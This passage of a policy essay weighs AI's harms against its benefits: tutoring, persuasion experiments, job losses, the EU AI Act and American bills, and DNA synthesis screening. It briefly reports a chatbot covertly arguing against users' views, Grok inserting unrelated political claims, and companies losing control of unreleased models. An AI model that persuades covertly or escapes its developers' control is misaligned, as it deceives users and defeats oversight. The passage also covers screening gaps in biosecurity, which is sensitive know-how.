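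A student who dislikes a strict AI tutor can open another chatbot, so changing the setting, for example by holding more supervised tests, may work better than changing the tool. A school ban on AI would stop students from outsourcing their homework, but it would also take away the explanations AI gives them.

Teachers' use of AI can harm students who don't use it themselves. Researchers gave secondary-school teachers in Turkey an AI tool, which they used mostly to generate materials that they barely revised. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the tool. Test scores fell among students of the weaker teachers, but not overall. An earlier study in England found that AI cut the time teachers spent preparing lessons, with no detectable loss in the quality of their plans. Teachers who checked the materials might therefore still save some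 time.

Most of the studies of students took place in universities, and few followed anyone for long, so they do not show whether years of AI use leave people less educated.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for set positions on British policy in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models still shifted listeners' views 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

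In another of their experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else. Professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words a message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied in under a second. When researchers limited them to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. A model that can persuade people to give to charity can therefore also persuade them of a false claim.

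Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a developer can keep the useful half of this skill. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for or against it. One group's model had permission to lie, while another's had instructions to use only accurate arguments. Belief changed by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

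| Instruction | Rise in belief when the model promoted the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| May lie | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The accuracy instruction cut the harmful effect by about 62% and the useful one by about 15%, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. This gives a Targetedness Ratio of about 4 under Anderljung and Hazell's formula, compared with 1 for withdrawing the model. The remaining harm is harder to remove because the model could still choose true facts that suggest a false conclusion. The instruction helps both when someone deliberately spreads a falsehood, which is misuse, and when a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory gives the model the same task.

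How much a chatbot persuades people also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. With some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

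The chatbot had few chances to persuade people covertly. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. The mentions were also short. Users still rated this chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and said they were less willing to recommend it.

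A persuasive model does not persuade people about subjects they never discuss with it, and society can reduce the harm from persuasion without making models worse at explaining things. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and watch for a political shift in its answers. Their result may understate what a determined company could do, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade.

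The models' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again five to ten months later.

Even honest persuasion can leave someone worse off. When one party wins a vote by argument, its rival doesn't get that vote, and a pound given to Save the Children may mean a pound less for another charity, though the experiment did not measure this. No change to the model can remove that loss, because the vote or donation is the benefit the user wanted.

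Society can change who gets to use the skill. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap, widely available AI could help small charities compete with richer ones. They also think power could go to whoever can afford the best models. If all sides have equally good models, their advantages may cancel out, but the companies that supply the models could still favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

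### Work

Suppose a company replaces a customer-service worker who earns $50,000 a year with a model that costs $10,000. The company saves $40,000 because it no longer pays the worker's wage, so its saving and the worker's loss have the same cause. If it kept the worker on but had no extra work for them, it would save nothing.

Suppose a company replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year with an AI system, and pays the supplier $10,000 a year for it. The company's owners keep the other $40,000, unless competition forces them to pass some of it on to customers. If the worker finds another job at $45,000, the company could make up the missing $5,000 every year and still be $35,000 better off, but it has no obligation to do so. Separating the harm from the benefit here means compensating the worker from the gains of others, through taxes, severance pay or wage insurance.

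However, part of the worker's loss benefits nobody. Goldman Sachs estimates that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a job (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). At $50,000 a year, five weeks' pay is about $4,800. The company's saving doesn't depend on how long the worker is unemployed, so retraining or help with the job search could reduce this loss without reducing the saving, although somebody has to pay for the help.

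The number of people affected so far is uncertain. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs blamed on AI since May 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares these with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, but those jobs don't help a graphic designer who lacks the skills to do them. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the damage is concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

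In *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, Faisal (2026) points out that the bank has not shown how it counted these layoffs. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A count of layoffs also leaves out people companies never hired. Faisal cites an August study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than expected.

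Workers' share of income has fallen to a record low, but AI probably explains little of the fall. The official American figure was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

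Labor's share of US national income began to fall long before chatbots. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve official Barr as saying that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom.

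Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. If total income grows from 100 to 120 while the workers' share drops from 55% to 50%, workers receive 60 instead of 55. In the second quarter of 2026, though, Daco estimated that pay after inflation was flat or slightly down.

### Ordinary technology or something faster

Tractors and spreadsheets also displaced workers, calculators reduced people's practice at arithmetic, and advertisers were skilled at persuasion long before chatbots. If such effects follow every useful technology, AI may need only ordinary social policy, such as unemployment insurance, better teaching and rules on advertising. The employment record mostly supports this objection so far. Goldman Sachs compares the lasting harm to workers displaced by AI with that from the past 40 years of technological change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived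 in 2026*, reports that the bank considers the wave of layoffs delayed. But a delay gives governments time to prepare.

One reply is that AI may move faster than ordinary policy can. Daco describes how, in the 1990s, a few large firms took the early gains from computing, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. AI might not follow the same timetable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports the bank's forecast and its finding that companies have historically waited for recessions to make automation layoffs.

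One in 11 workers in an American workforce of more than 160 million is about 15 million people, roughly 70 times the layoffs counted so far. That would be a million people a year if spread over 15 years, but more than seven million a year if it happened during a two-year recession, when few employers are hiring. Retraining schemes that could handle the slower pace might fail at the faster one. The one-in-11 figure is a forecast, and both the number of people affected and the timing are uncertain.

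Another reply is that a company can change one instruction and alter what its chatbot tells millions of people that day, while a canvassing firm has to persuade people one at a time. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The experiment on basic income showed that a chatbot can reach people without persuading them. But a shift of 1 percentage point among ten million voters would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

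Both replies support preparing social policy early more than they support weakening the models. A less capable model would protect some jobs but sacrifice the savings. Slower adoption would give workers longer to adjust, and would delay the savings rather than eliminate them.

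## Rules on uses and rules on models

A law on AI has to apply to something officials can identify. It can apply to a use, such as screening job applicants, or to a company that builds models. It can also apply to models that have certain capabilities, or to those whose training took more than a certain amount of computing power. The choice depends partly on where lawmakers think they can separate harm from benefit.

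### Four things a law can apply to

A use-based rule applies to what someone does with AI. For example, it could bar an employer from using a model to reject applicants by race but still let the employer use that model to write letters. The rule assumes that harmful uses can be separated from beneficial ones, even when both rely on the same capability. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists several American bills of this kind, including one that would raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. Such rules suit harms that come from the intended use, because regulators can find an employer or a bank and check its records. They are poorly suited to harms that a model causes before anyone has put it to use, such as breaking into another company's systems during testing.

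A model-based rule applies to a model or its developer because of what the model can do. It might require tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and safeguards if it can. Such a rule makes sense if nobody can reliably tell dangerous users from harmless ones after the model is released, or if a single failure would be intolerable. It can stop a criminal nobody has identified yet, but only if the tests find the danger. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* cites a warning from Ho and two colleagues that testing before deployment cannot identify every risk. The rule also misses harms that even fairly weak models can cause, such as discrimination against job applicants.

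An entity-based rule applies to a company because of its size or spending, and governs how the company works. It might cover who can copy a model's parameters, or what the company does with a model it has not released. Officials don't have to decide which capabilities or uses are harmful before the rule applies. But it leaves out small companies and anyone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals.

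Computing power is a stand-in for capability. Its advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A common rule of thumb is:

Training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train. The EU's threshold for training compute is 10²⁵ operations, and the usual American one is 10²⁶. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of the American one.

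A threshold like this ignores what the model is for. It would miss MegaSyn, a small program that could search for poisons, but would cover a very large model that only translates. It also goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds a year, then in two years a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models would need only a ninth as much computation and would fall below the American threshold.

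### The two layers of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act based its rules almost entirely on how AI systems would be used. The legal duties attached to a system depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its supplier specified in the instructions and advertising. The draft prohibited a few uses and classed others as high-risk, including hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Suppliers of high-risk systems would have to manage the risks, keep records and let a person oversee the results. Suppliers of most other software would have few duties or none. This approach suited a company that sells exam-marking software, because it knows what its customers will do with the product.

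A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) describes how the EU's governments proposed direct rules for general-purpose AI in late 2022, as did the European Parliament in June 2023. It also explains that rules on uses were not enough because applications often inherit risks from the model they are built on, so one shortcoming can spread to thousands of products. If the law regulated only uses, thousands of companies would each be responsible for a fault that only the model's developer could find.

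The final law, which came into force in August 2024, therefore regulates models as well as uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-weight models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or its number of users.

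The two layers divide responsibility sensibly. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to score loan applicants, the law's high-risk rules cover the scoring, while the model's developer is responsible for the risk that the model could help someone carry out a large cyberattack. A company that sells a general chatbot for marking exams takes on the duties of a supplier of a high-risk system, even though it didn't train the model.

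The Act's rules on models and its rules on systems fit together less neatly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the law treats a model as a component and a system as a particular setup that people can use. Lawmakers added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared, but they kept the existing definition of a "serious incident", which was written for systems. If a model caused damage while its developer was still experimenting with it, the developer might argue that no system was involved and that it had nothing to report.

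The act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of what "dual use" originally meant. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that the act never applies that term to AI models, whereas a 2023 US executive order did.

The rules on models were an afterthought, but they took effect before most of the rules on uses. The prohibitions began to apply in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models. The rules on high-risk uses were due to apply the same month, but in May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The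 negotiators also agreed to prohibit systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

For now, the developer of a very large model has to assess whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, while an employer who uses the same model to reject applicants has no high-risk duties under the act, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The delay suggests that use-based rules are harder to write than their supporters often assume, because someone has to decide what counts as accurate enough for each use, such as marking exams or scoring credit.

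### Newsom's veto and California's second attempt

The American argument over whether to regulate uses or models became prominent with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any others expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing power in 2024. A developer could then claim an exemption by determining that its model was not capable of causing massive harm.

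Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

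The first objection is that size is a poor proxy for danger. Lawmakers could meet it by also covering smaller models that tests show to have dangerous capabilities, which would make the law more model-based. The objection about basic functions is the one that supports regulating applications, and it resembles Andreessen Horowitz's point about hammers.

Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that the duties fell on the developer, so a shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would not have needed its own safety plan. The shop would have avoided the paperwork, but the developer's safeguards could still have affected it, for example if a filter blocked too much or the developer delayed a release.

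California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, praised it for focusing on large companies and exempting start-ups. Anthropic's framework under the law covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

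Disclosure takes almost nothing away from lawful users, but it prevents harm only indirectly, by making it embarrassing or expensive for a company to neglect a risk it has written down. Anthropic said that the law would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did. If so, the law's main early effect was to stop them from quietly dropping those practices.

### Regulating the company

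In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies rather than individual models. The law would apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. They argued that thresholds for models become outdated because developers keep changing how they make models more capable. Much of the danger also arises inside the company, from stolen secrets or from staff using powerful models before release. Regulators already oversee banks and insurers as organisations, without approving each loan or policy.

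The proposal protects small developers and their customers from rules meant for a few very large companies. But spending is also an imperfect proxy for danger. A company that copied a leading model cheaply could become dangerous without spending enough to come under the law, and a large company with harmless products might be covered needlessly.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, combines the approaches. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer of such models has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, and a "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones also face assessments by government-licensed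 evaluators. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says the bill concentrates on a "handful of companies".

A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would escape those duties, however capable its model. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, recommended that a law use several thresholds and that passing any one of them be enough. That would cover the laboratory with no sales, but also more companies that pose little danger.

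The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to change the law.

### Lawbreakers and lawful users

Rules on uses do little to deter people who intend to break them. Someone planning a mass killing already faces the heaviest sentence a court can impose, so an extra penalty for using AI would add no deterrent. Many fraudsters live abroad and expect never to be caught. A rule on developers can take effect before a crime is committed, and it has to change the behaviour of a few companies instead of millions of users.

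Some harms also happen before a model has any users or applications, and a law on applications would do little to address them. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The organisations asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

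The best argument against rules on models is that they affect everything people do with a model. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June is an example. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. The concern was hacking, but people who used Fable for contracts or homework lost it too. The withdrawal added very little security, because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

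Model-based rules don't reach every criminal either. A government can order a company within its territory to add safeguards, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that a foreign company has already published. Hugging Face's staff switched to such a model, and a criminal could do the same. The argument for model-based rules is therefore strongest while the dangerous capability exists only in models that a few companies host.

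A rule on a model can restrict some uses and leave others available. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The companies would have to be able to suspend particular accounts or uses as well as shut down the whole system, and regulators could choose a measure to suit the threat. If criminals were abusing a model's hacking skills, the government could ask the company to restrict those skills and still let students use the model for homework. Such a restriction would be only as effective as the company's filters, and it would work only on a model the company hosts.

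A use-based rule can also apply to a product regardless of what the supplier says it is for. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model law for American states, requires independent testing of chatbots "foreseeably used by minors". A company that could foresee teenagers using its chatbot would need the testing even if it advertised the chatbot to adults. The same wording would be less helpful for other uses of a general-purpose model, because almost any use of such a model is foreseeable.

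For most harms, choosing between rules on uses and rules on models is easier than the dispute suggests. Rules on uses suit hiring discrimination, because the employer is usually a lawful business that will change its software if the law requires it, and the model's developer cannot see how the employer treats applicants. A person who wants a pathogen will not obey such rules, but the developer can test whether the model would help them, so rules on models fit better. Hacking is harder to place because the harm can be very large and the offender ignores the law, but defenders need the same capability every day.

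American politicians have begun to divide regulation between levels of government along similar lines. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but not from regulating how people use or deploy them. In ClearanceJobs' *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Would Reshape AI Regulation* (2026), a security executive said that businesses which deploy AI could still be fully exposed to local rules.

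Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained in a statement quoted by the Miami Herald that the draft did not address discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, deepfakes or harm to young people's mental health. A law about catastrophic capabilities was unlikely to cover these. The complaint is stronger if Congress passes rules on models and nobody writes rules on uses, or if federal law overrides state rules on uses as well as state rules on models.

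### Four current proposals compared

By December 2026 lawmakers and interest groups had put forward several competing texts. The table compares what four of them apply to.

| Proposal | What brings a model under it | What it requires or restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Training computation, then the developer's revenue and spending | Published frameworks, audits and licensed evaluators | Models below the computing threshold |
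| Anthropic's draft (October) | For a block, an imminent catastrophe from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | Independent evaluation, and a court order to block release or use | State laws on child safety and civil rights |
| China's draft export controls (October) | A place on a list of controlled technologies | Deploying restricted models abroad | Foreign access through a website or programming interface |
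| AI Threat Prevention Act (December) | Danger from cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control | Independent testing before use or deployment, and a ban on the most dangerous systems | Nothing on the ground that the intended use is harmless |

The FRONTIER Act comes close to writing the misuse-use tradeoff into law. It treats protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This test compares having the model with not having it. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion a year to its users and carries an expected $50 billion of catastrophic harm, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would remove $40 billion of that harm. The model passes without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed its risks, even though adding the safeguard would be better.

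The FRONTIER Act also has a clause about marginal risk. It does not count information from a model as a catastrophic risk if people can get much the same information from a source other than another general-purpose model. This avoids part of the rising-baseline problem, because a company could not excuse its model's answers by pointing to a rival's. A looser clause covers help with making a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and leaves open whether help from an open-weight model counts as publicly available. A developer could argue that once such a model can troubleshoot an experiment, everyone already has that help.

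Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar for stopping a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

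The word "imminent" makes this less of a rule on models than it appears. A test can show that a model is able to help someone make a weapon, but not that anyone is about to ask it to. If courts read the word strictly, the government would need evidence of a particular threat as well as a dangerous capability, and by the time it had that evidence, the model might already be in use.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points to another clause, which would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. This requirement is reasonable because a block stops lawful uses too. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who kept to the draft's list would consider only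 the harm of blocking the model.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the role of the courts in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He compared the procedure to emergency orders over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and said that such a large power needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. The Fable episode gives some support to both views. The government was able to act quickly without a new law, but it acted on a case whose weakness a judge might have noticed.

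Rules on capabilities also depend on who does the testing. In June Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The October draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's treatment of state laws and wants to make clear that states can set standards for evaluators.

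The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on December 4, goes furthest in regulating the system itself. It would require independent safety testing before a system is used or deployed. Covering use matters because companies often work with a model internally before they sell it. The proposal would ban the most dangerous systems outright, along with any benefits they might have, instead of trying to separate those benefits from the harms. A vaccine laboratory could not get such a system by proving its identity, as it can under trusted access.

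On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed draft controls on technology that leaves the country. According to AsiaOne, they list 23 AI technologies and cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The Centre for Future Generations notes that older export controls, the EU's regulation and the 42-country Wassenaar Arrangement, similarly exempt software that is generally available to the public.

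The draft's restrictions therefore depend on who runs the model and where. A hospital in Jakarta could send questions to a restricted model in Shanghai, but the developer might need a licence to install the same model on a server in Jakarta. This makes some sense as a way to separate harm from benefit, because a company that keeps the model at home can still screen requests and close accounts, though the draft does not require it to do either. A fraudster in Jakarta could also use the model in Shanghai, so the draft is better suited to keeping technology from rivals than to preventing misuse, which the ministry also gave as an aim.

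## Physical inputs, defences and liability

A model's answer is rarely enough to hurt anyone, which counts against the fifth premise of the inseparability argument, that nothing outside the model can stop the harm. Someone with the design for a virus still needs the DNA, and a fraudulent email works only if the recipient believes it. Even if an attack succeeds, the police may catch the attacker, and a court may order someone to pay damages.

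### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, somebody gains the capabilities they need, which may include materials and equipment as well as AI. Then the misuse causes harm by some route, such as a message sent to a victim's inbox. Afterwards, other people respond by punishing the offender, helping the victim or changing the rules. If someone tries to make sexual images of a real person without consent, for example, a developer could keep its image generator from producing them, a social network could stop them from spreading, and a court could convict whoever made them.

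Later measures usually interfere with fewer beneficial uses because the people applying them know more about what happened. When someone asks a model how best to hack a certain network, the developer can't tell whether the network's owner has agreed to a test. After a break-in, investigators can ask the owner. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect later measures to do better on the misuse-use tradeoff. They point out that society already handles most crime by punishing offenders rather than by keeping useful things from everyone. The law can also sometimes act before harm occurs, as it does with attempted murder.

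Some early measures work by making later ones easier. A developer can put an invisible mark in the images its model generates. The mark helps a social network label the images as AI-generated, though it doesn't stop anyone from making them. Marks in text are less dependable, because another program may remove them by paraphrasing the text.

Later measures come too late when the harm is sudden and very large. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons. Defending against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to stop the weapons from spreading. Chemical attacks are also hard to defend against because there are too many possible targets to protect.

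However, acting early does not have to mean restricting AI. For new toxins, Anderljung and Hazell think controls on other inputs probably matter even more. Someone with MegaSyn's list of predicted poisons would still have to obtain the ingredients for one and make it, and companies that synthesise chemicals can refuse dangerous orders.

### How DNA screening works

Controls of this kind are best developed for synthetic DNA. Biologists once needed a sample of an organism to get its genes. Now they can send a sequence to a company that makes the DNA, or print it themselves with a benchtop machine. The technology has obvious benefits. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a June 2026 strategy paper, the US Centers for Disease Control built a synthetic Ebola virus to test more quickly whether treatments worked.

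Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. Screening typically goes like this:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they are a suitable person to handle the material.
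2. Software compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If there is a match, the supplier asks for more evidence, such as proof that a biosafety committee has approved the work.
4. The supplier ships the order or refuses it, and may report it to the authorities.

Screening DNA orders resembles trusted access to an AI model, since both consider what is requested and who is asking. But a refused DNA order is harder to get round, because a person refused access to a hosted model may be able to download another one, while physical DNA can't be downloaded. Screening also works whether the customer got the sequence from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

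### What American policy requires

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

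Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards for screening systems and check that the systems meet them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy will not take full effect until October 2027.

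The policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. Suppliers with both covered and uncovered customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Closing this gap would take a law. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill.

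Support for a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA companies. The law would benefit AI companies because less would depend on their own filters. Responsible DNA companies would also stop losing business to competitors that skip screening.

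An American law would not bind a foreign supplier that sells only abroad. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that rules on access to the American market could lead foreign companies to screen without a treaty. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

### What tests of DNA suppliers found

In October 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. They ordered on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work and asked for delivery to an office. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's own screening association. Only one supplier noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety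 approval. The IFP strategy describes its own 2025 order for a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which was sent to a shared office without anyone asking the buyers any questions.

Tests of the software gave much better results. AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, and a program that searches for known sequences might then miss it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four recently updated screening programs on fragments of such redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after being upgraded. Horvitz still considers new approaches urgent, because the AI tools that redesign proteins are improving too.

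Horvitz tested software, while the MIT researchers tested whole companies, including whether anyone questioned why an office needed viral DNA. Good software can't prevent harm at a company that doesn't use it or ignores its warnings. The new policy addresses this by having NIST test both suppliers and software, but NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress has not yet secured.

Labelling AI designs might help the software. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a watermark in AI-designed proteins without damaging their function. A DNA company could then recognise where a design came from. Watermarking would presumably do little about designs from open-weight models, whose users could leave the watermark out.

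Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both customers and orders by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers are lax. If four in five suppliers caught dangerous orders, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would succeed one time in five, and a buyer who needed five separate orders to succeed would do so about once in 3,000 attempts. A buyer who knew which suppliers were lax would succeed every time. Reporting dangerous orders also matters, because without it a buyer could keep trying until someone shipped the order.

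Wang's Chinese-language news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) collects experts' views of the new policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes it but worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide limit and about people who don't depend on federal grants. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Older benchtop machines remain in use because the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

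Governments do not always guard other physical inputs well either. *US government sold off old lab equipment despite biosecurity risk* (Cathell, 2026) reports that federal agencies sold used laboratory equipment that was on export lists because it could be used in biological warfare. Premise 5 is false for biology because a supplier can stop an order that a model helped to design, but in 2026 nobody can rely on suppliers to do so.

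### Harms with no physical bottleneck

Hacking, writing propaganda and making sexual images of a classmate require little more than a computer and an internet connection, so suppliers have no chance to notice a suspicious order for ingredients.

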